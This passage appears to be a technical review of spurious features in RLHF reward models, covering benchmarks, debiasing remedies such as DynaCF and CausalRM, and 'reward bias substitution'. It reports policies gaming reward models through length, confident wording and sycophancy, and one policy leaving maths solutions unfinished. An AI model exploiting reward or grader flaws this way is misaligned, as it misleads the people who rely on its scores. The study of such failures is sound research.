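In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, each person made 20 choices. The named directions predicted choices better than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. They also did at least as well as the ten unnamed directions along which the options varied most, so using named directions did not reduce accuracy. Corrections added another 2.3 to 4.5 points for dilemmas. For films, choosing a new level for each statement added 2.6 points, but only keeping or removing statements changed accuracy by −0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

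People still preferred the corrected summaries in that last condition, so their approval is a poor test of a description's accuracy. The editing works as intended, since each correction changes a known weight and usually improves the predictions.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method to chatbot responses, but did not run an experiment with people. The 15 dimensions they found, such as conciseness, structure and clarity, accounted for only 6% of the variation between responses in the embedding, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. Much of the remaining 94% may be unrelated to preferences, but if it contains a bias, users have no statement to correct.

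## Which remedies for spurious features work, and what do they cost?

A developer who suspects that a reward model overrates length or confident wording can change the preference pairs, the embedding, or the reward during policy training. Each approach has improved scores in published tests, but most of those tests use a fixed set of responses, while a policy generates new ones throughout training.

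### Testing content and style separately

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can tell a right answer from a subtly wrong one when their style varies. It covers chat, maths, code and safety. The right and wrong responses each come in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with headings and lists, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. These split evenly into Easy, where the right response has the richer style; Normal, where the styles match; and Hard, where the wrong response has the richer style. A model that always scored the richer style higher would get 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard, while random guessing would get 50% on all three.

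RewardBench 2 has more kinds of task but doesn't vary style in this way. In most of them, the reward model has to pick the one right response out of four. The categories are factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and Ties, where several answers are right.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, report scores on both benchmarks for three public reward models and for four that they trained themselves.

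| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 78.0 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 67.3 | 75.8 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, plain Bradley–Terry | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 66.1 |
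| Qwen3 8B, plain Bradley–Terry | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 72.2 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 74.2 | 68.0 |

Every model in the table loses between 23 and 50 points from Easy to Hard, which shows how much style matters. The table also shows that the two benchmarks measure different things, since the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model has the lowest RM-Bench average and the highest RewardBench 2 score. Some reward models score higher than these, such as Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model, which had already reached 82.4% on RM-Bench in 2025.

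### Changing the data

The simplest remedy is to balance the dataset. Suppose the longer response won 7,000 of 10,000 pairs. Keeping the 3,000 pairs that the shorter response won and a random 3,000 of the others removes the link between length and winning, but it discards 40% of the data, along with any evidence that readers wanted the longer responses. Balancing also works only for features that somebody has listed, and balancing length, formatting and tone together may leave very few pairs.

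Another option is to create counterfactual responses, which change a surface cue but keep the content. *reWordBench* (2025) describes reward models trained to give paraphrases similar scores. This training roughly halved the accuracy drop that altered inputs caused on RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, and policies aligned with these models won up to 59% of comparisons against policies aligned with a standard reward model. *RRM* also adds artificial examples to the training data, aiming to remove cues that don't depend on the prompt, such as length and format.

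DynaCF uses counterfactuals only to measure how much the reward model relies on surface cues. It works as follows:

1. Before training, fixed rules rewrite each chosen response. They strip headings and bullet points, cut repetition, or replace confident phrases with neutral ones. A check discards any rewrite that shares too few tokens with the original or, in maths and code, loses a number.
2. The first 5% of training uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.
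3. After that, the current reward model scores the rewrites of every pair in the batch. The pair's sensitivity s is the average absolute change in the reward gap, plus a penalty for each rewrite that now scores below the rejected response.
4. The pair's loss is −w log σ(Δ), where Δ is the original reward gap and w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

Suppose the chosen response has a reward of 1.6 and the rejected one 0.5. If removing the bullet points lowers the chosen response's reward to 1.0, the gap shrinks from 1.1 to 0.5, so the sensitivity is 0.6 and the weight is 0.4. If the reward instead falls to 0.4, the gap changes by 1.2 and the weight drops to its minimum of 0.1.

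This is in effect a soft form of balancing. If 99 pairs push the model towards longer responses and one pushes it towards shorter ones, reducing the weight of each of the 99 to 0.1 changes the ratio from 99:1 to about 10:1. NormBT also reweights pairs, but by the distance between the two responses' embeddings. DynaCF doesn't need a list of biased pairs, but somebody still has to write rules that define a surface cue. DynaCF can also reduce the weight of pairs in which the annotator really did prefer the bullet points.

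The reward models in the table were trained on HelpSteer3. For the 4-billion-parameter model, DynaCF raised the Hard score by 8.7 points while the Easy score hardly changed, so the model didn't simply learn to score plain text higher. The Normal score rose too, by 3.8 points, although style can't decide those comparisons. But the Hard score only reached 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. The gains were smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model, and its score on RewardBench 2 improved by only 0.1 points.

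The timing of the measurements was critical. When the team computed the weights once, before training, the 4-billion-parameter model's RM-Bench average fell from 69.0% to 66.4%. A new score head hasn't learned any preferences yet, so its sensitivities mean little. This result is also a rough control, showing that reducing the weight of more or less arbitrary pairs doesn't help. Using the rewrites as extra training pairs gave slightly worse results than using them only as a test. That seems to conflict with the gains from training on paraphrases in *reWordBench*, though the two methods use different rewrites and losses.

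Liu, Miao and colleagues put the extra computation at 12% to 13%, but they calculated it from the number of operations the hardware performed per hour, which measures how busy the hardware was, not how many preference pairs it processed. Scoring up to four or six rewrites per pair could plausibly increase computation by half. The researchers also didn't use the reward models to train a policy.

### Changing the embedding

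An earlier idea was to stop reward training from damaging the embedding. A reward model starts with useful hidden states and a random score head, and the first updates from that head can distort features that took a great deal of text to learn. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore keep the language head alongside the score head and train both on the same hidden states. The loss is

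(1 − α) · Bradley–Terry loss + α · text-generation loss.

The second term is motivated by an imagined adversary, a policy that produces whatever responses the reward model overrates. With a KL penalty, the adversary's best policy has a known formula. Substituting it into the training problem yields two extra losses, the DPO loss and a loss for imitating the chosen responses. Using only the imitation loss worked best when data was scarce. It also adds the least overhead, since it needs neither a second model nor more data.

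With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, the extra loss raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2% on held-out pairs and from 73.4% to 79.8% on an unfamiliar test set about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The benefit was greater with less data. On both unfamiliar test sets, a regularised model trained on 40,000 pairs beat the plain model trained on 400,000. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 40,000 pairs, the RewardBench score rose from 68.2% to 78.3%.

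The method also remained effective when policies were optimised against the regularised reward models. Yang, Ding and colleagues used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model as the "true" judge and drew up to 405 responses per prompt for best-of-n sampling. The responses picked by the regularised Mistral model gained 1.5 points of true reward, against 0.5 for the plain one. In PPO with the plain models, true reward soon began to fall while the models' own scores kept rising. However, the judge was trained on the same dataset, so it may have some of the same biases.

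This method doesn't identify which features are spurious, so it can also preserve the base model's biases. This may have happened with the two reward models that differed on "love" and "freedom".

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate the useful information in the embedding from the rest. Their method, CausalRM, turns the embedding h into two shorter vectors, c with 128 entries and n with 512. The score head takes only c as input. In training, both vectors include random noise, and the loss has five terms.

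| Term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss on rewards computed from c | 1 | Makes c predict preferences |
| KL divergence of c from a standard normal distribution | 0.001 | Limits how much information c carries |
| KL divergence of n from a standard normal distribution | 0.001 | Does the same for n |
| Squared error when rebuilding h from c and n together | 0.001 | Prevents the model from discarding information |
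| Bradley–Terry loss of a second head that sees only n | −0.05 | Removes information about preferences from n |

The second head learns to predict preferences from n. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the head's gradient during backpropagation, so the rest of the network learns to make that prediction harder.

It's not obvious why this should work. The adversary pushes anything that predicts the labels out of n. If longer answers usually win, length predicts the labels, so the adversary pushes information about length towards c, where the score head can use it. The split also doesn't restrict the final model. Every step from h to the reward is linear once the noise is switched off, so the reward is still u·h for some vector u. The paper proves that the right split can be recovered, but only under assumptions about how the data vary, and a preference dataset may not satisfy them.

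The results are nevertheless good. In one test, the team added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in HH-RLHF. Picking the response with the prefix, and guessing when both or neither had it, would match 80% of the training labels. An ordinary reward model achieves only 71% on clean test pairs, so training strongly favors relying on the prefix. In the test pairs, 30% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones had the prefix, so it didn't help predict which response was preferred.

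The next table compares 7-billion-parameter reward models on these test pairs. InfoRM passes the whole embedding through a single bottleneck, and GoalRM trains the embedding to separate good responses from bad ones. MMD uses information about the prefix to penalise differences associated with it.

| Method | HH-RLHF accuracy | Change from clean data | Accuracy on other datasets | Change from clean data |
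|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2 | −11.4 | 53.9 | −5.8 |
| GoalRM | 62.2 | −8.9 | 56.9 | −3.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.8 | −4.0 | 57.3 | −2.5 |
| MMD | 67.1 | – | 57.9 | – |
| CausalRM | 70.6 | −1.7 | 61.2 | −1.1 |

If the prefixes in the test pairs were assigned independently, exactly one response would have the prefix in 42% of pairs. A model that judged those pairs only by the prefix, and was as accurate as usual on the rest, would score about 62%. The standard model scored slightly worse. CausalRM almost ignored the prefix. Without the adversarial head, its accuracy on HH-RLHF fell by 3.3 points. The paper calls the prefix test a test of sycophancy, but a fixed string at the start of a response has little to do with agreeing with a user's false belief.

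To test for length bias, the team grouped chosen solutions to maths problems by length and compared the groups' average rewards. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for MMD and 0.12 for ODIN, a method with a separate head for length. This test is weaker because long solutions tend to belong to hard problems and rewards for different prompts have no common zero point, so the averages shouldn't necessarily be equal. Changing the length of one solution while keeping its content would have been more informative.

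CausalRM adds little training time, taking 6.5 hours against 6.2 for a standard model. Neither CausalRM nor DynaCF was compared directly with the regularised hidden states of Yang, Ding and colleagues. The closest evidence comes from CausalRM's term for rebuilding h, which also protects information in the embedding. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on familiar maths problems and 2.5 on unfamiliar ones. Preserving information therefore helped more on unfamiliar data, as it did for Yang, Ding and colleagues. The method in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Ye, 2025) learns features that stay the same under chosen transformations of the text, and it also improved accuracy on unfamiliar data.

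### Constraining or updating the reward

Some remedies, such as Hong and colleagues' sum-to-zero penalty, limit how extreme the rewards can get rather than changing the features. A linear reward is proportional to the length of the hidden state, so the penalty also discourages unusually long hidden states. But rewards of 10 and −10 satisfy the constraint as well as 1 and −1 do, so it mostly discourages outliers that aren't offset by rewards of the opposite sign.

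The penalty helped in all four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar prompts with responses from familiar or unfamiliar language models. When 8-billion-parameter reward models were used to train a policy, its answers became 40% shorter and its AlpacaEval win rate rose by 7%. The penalty brought no gain in the smaller-scale comparison with NormBT.

The method of Huang, Xia and colleagues instead adapts the reward model to the policy as it changes. An attention layer summarises the policy's hidden states into one vector, and the method mixes this vector with the reward model's own embedding. The policy's share of the mix starts at zero and grows during training. The method updates only the attention layer and the score head, so it adds little computation.

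With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the method raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating the score head without the hidden states gave 31.0%, and replacing the states with random noise gave 25.4%, so the states contribute to the gain. Responses also became about 8% shorter.

The reward model seems less likely to entrench its own mistakes on familiar prompts, since its accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. A second loss term is harder to defend because it standardises the rewards within each group of responses before sharpening their differences. It therefore treats a group whose rewards differ by 0.001 like one whose rewards differ by 1. According to the paper, noise cancels out on average, but in any one group the term still favours whichever response happened to score highest.

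### Does the bias just move elsewhere?

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) raise a serious objection to all these remedies in *Reward Bias Substitution*, arguing that removing one bias often shifts optimisation pressure onto another. For example, if a reward model no longer favours length but still favours confident wording, training will exploit the preference for confident wording instead. This can happen when spurious features are correlated with each other and each partly predicts quality. Developers miss the problem when they test a remedy on a fixed dataset and not on what the trained policy writes.

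Suppose the reward is 1.0 × length + 0.3 × confidence, with both features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the features are normally distributed and β is 1, the best policy shifts each feature's average by that feature's covariance with the reward. The table shows the shift in confidence for two starting policies, before and after a developer removes length from the reward.

| Starting policy | With the length bonus | Without it |
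|---|---|---|
| Longer answers hedge more (correlation −0.5) | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Length and confidence are unrelated | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The first policy's longer answers contain more hedging, so the length bonus had been lowering its confidence, and removing the bonus makes it more confident. Removing the bonus has no side effect on the second policy. The reward model is identical in both cases, so scoring a fixed set of responses cannot show the difference.

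Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes of a fix by what happens to the trained policy.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Other spurious features change |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A fixed test set provably can't distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in it. The proof constructs four starting policies that each lead to a different one of these outcomes, with the same reward model, fix and test set. This shows that a benchmark can be completely uninformative about a fix, but not how often that happens. A second proof shows that measuring true quality and every relevant feature in the trained policies is enough to tell the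 outcomes apart, which is nearly true by definition because these measurements define the outcomes. In practice, nobody has the true quality or a complete list of features.

The main experiment tested a length penalty by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on UltraFeedback prompts, using GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs for each setting.

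| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting policy's level, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the damage.

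This clearly shows that penalising length can reduce accuracy, which fell by 15 points on factual questions when responses became a sixth shorter. It is weaker evidence that the pressure moved from length to confidence. If the confidence and accuracy figures come from the same questions, the policy's overconfidence grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and the fall in accuracy accounts for 15 of them. The policy might have become less accurate because it wrote less before committing to an answer. The penalty was also a fixed amount, not an estimate of how much the reward model overrated length, so it may have been too large and rewarded brevity for its own sake. The paper's definitions still count this as harmful substitution, because another spurious feature changed and quality fell, and they don't require one to have caused the other. Asking the unpenalised policy for equally short answers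 would help to separate the effect of brevity from that of a shift to confidence.

Shorter answers aren't always worse. Hong and colleagues' penalty cut length by much more and improved the win rate. Their policy may have dropped padding while this one dropped useful text, but the two results also use different measures, since theirs is a win rate in chat and this one is accuracy on trivia.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two earlier remedies for length bias on five reward models, using best-of-n sampling. One remedy fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, this reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across pooled responses to different prompts. However, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning compare responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers,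 and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On school maths problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction. The length-controlled win rate rose in two cases and fell in two, and maths accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one. The other remedy, which removes a direction found by a linear probe, improved results for four of the five reward models.

The fix worked in some cases, and the probe mostly worked. The same concern applies to editing a single named feature in a reward model built on sparse features.

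**Length and sycophancy.** Penalizing length could also encourage sycophancy, because correcting someone takes more words than agreeing. The team collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

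### What should developers measure?

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none had enough evidence to rule out substitution. For five remedies, including the two they tested themselves, true quality fell in at least one setting. For another twelve, studies measured an improvement in the policy's responses but didn't track the other features. For the remaining thirteen, studies never measured the quality of the policy's own responses. None of the studies measured the policy's confidence, although penalising length is likely to discourage hedging.

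They recommend that anyone who proposes a remedy should:

- use the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short reinforcement learning run, and measure the quality of the results;
- track at least length, confidence and sycophancy in those results, whichever feature the remedy targets;
- report the scale of the rewards before and after, because a larger scale has the same effect as a weaker KL penalty;
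- repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.

Even a full set of these tests can rule out substitution only for features that someone measured. But the tests are practical to run, since best-of-n sampling needs no training, and it would already have exposed the problems with the length curve.

The remedies described here meet these standards to varying degrees.

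| Remedy | Extra cost | What the team measured in a policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| DynaCF | 12–13% by the team's estimate, probably more | Nothing |
| Text-generation loss | One extra loss, no extra model | Score from another reward model |
| CausalRM | About 5% more training time | Maths accuracy, win rates |
| Rewards that sum to zero | One extra penalty | Win rate, length |
| Updating with the policy's hidden states | A small attention layer, trained alongside the policy | Win rates, length |

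### Do better scores mean better policies?

Malik and colleagues found with RewardBench 2 that benchmark accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well, but predicts the results of reinforcement learning poorly once a reward model is reasonably good. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which the weakest PPO policy was the one trained with the reward model that scored highest on the original RewardBench.

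In maths experiments with CausalRM, Yang, Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies with four reward models and tested both the policies and the reward models on five unfamiliar sets of problems. The starting policy solved 80.0% of the problems.

| Reward model | Accuracy of the reward model on pairs | Problems solved by the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
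| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

The best reward model trained the best policy, but the other three reward models were within a point of each other, and their policies scored from 50% to 89%. The policy trained with InfoRM had started to leave its solutions unfinished, often without the box that marks the final answer, so the grading program had no answer to check. InfoRM's accuracy on ordinary pairs did not predict this, presumably because few of those pairs compared a finished solution with an unfinished one.

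RM-Bench is better designed for detecting a bias towards style because it varies style while holding content fixed. A higher Hard score means that a reward model is less easily misled by headings and length in the benchmark's responses. But it can't show what a policy will do with the biases that remain. A policy can find other ways to raise its reward, including some that no benchmark author anticipated, such as InfoRM's unfinished solutions.
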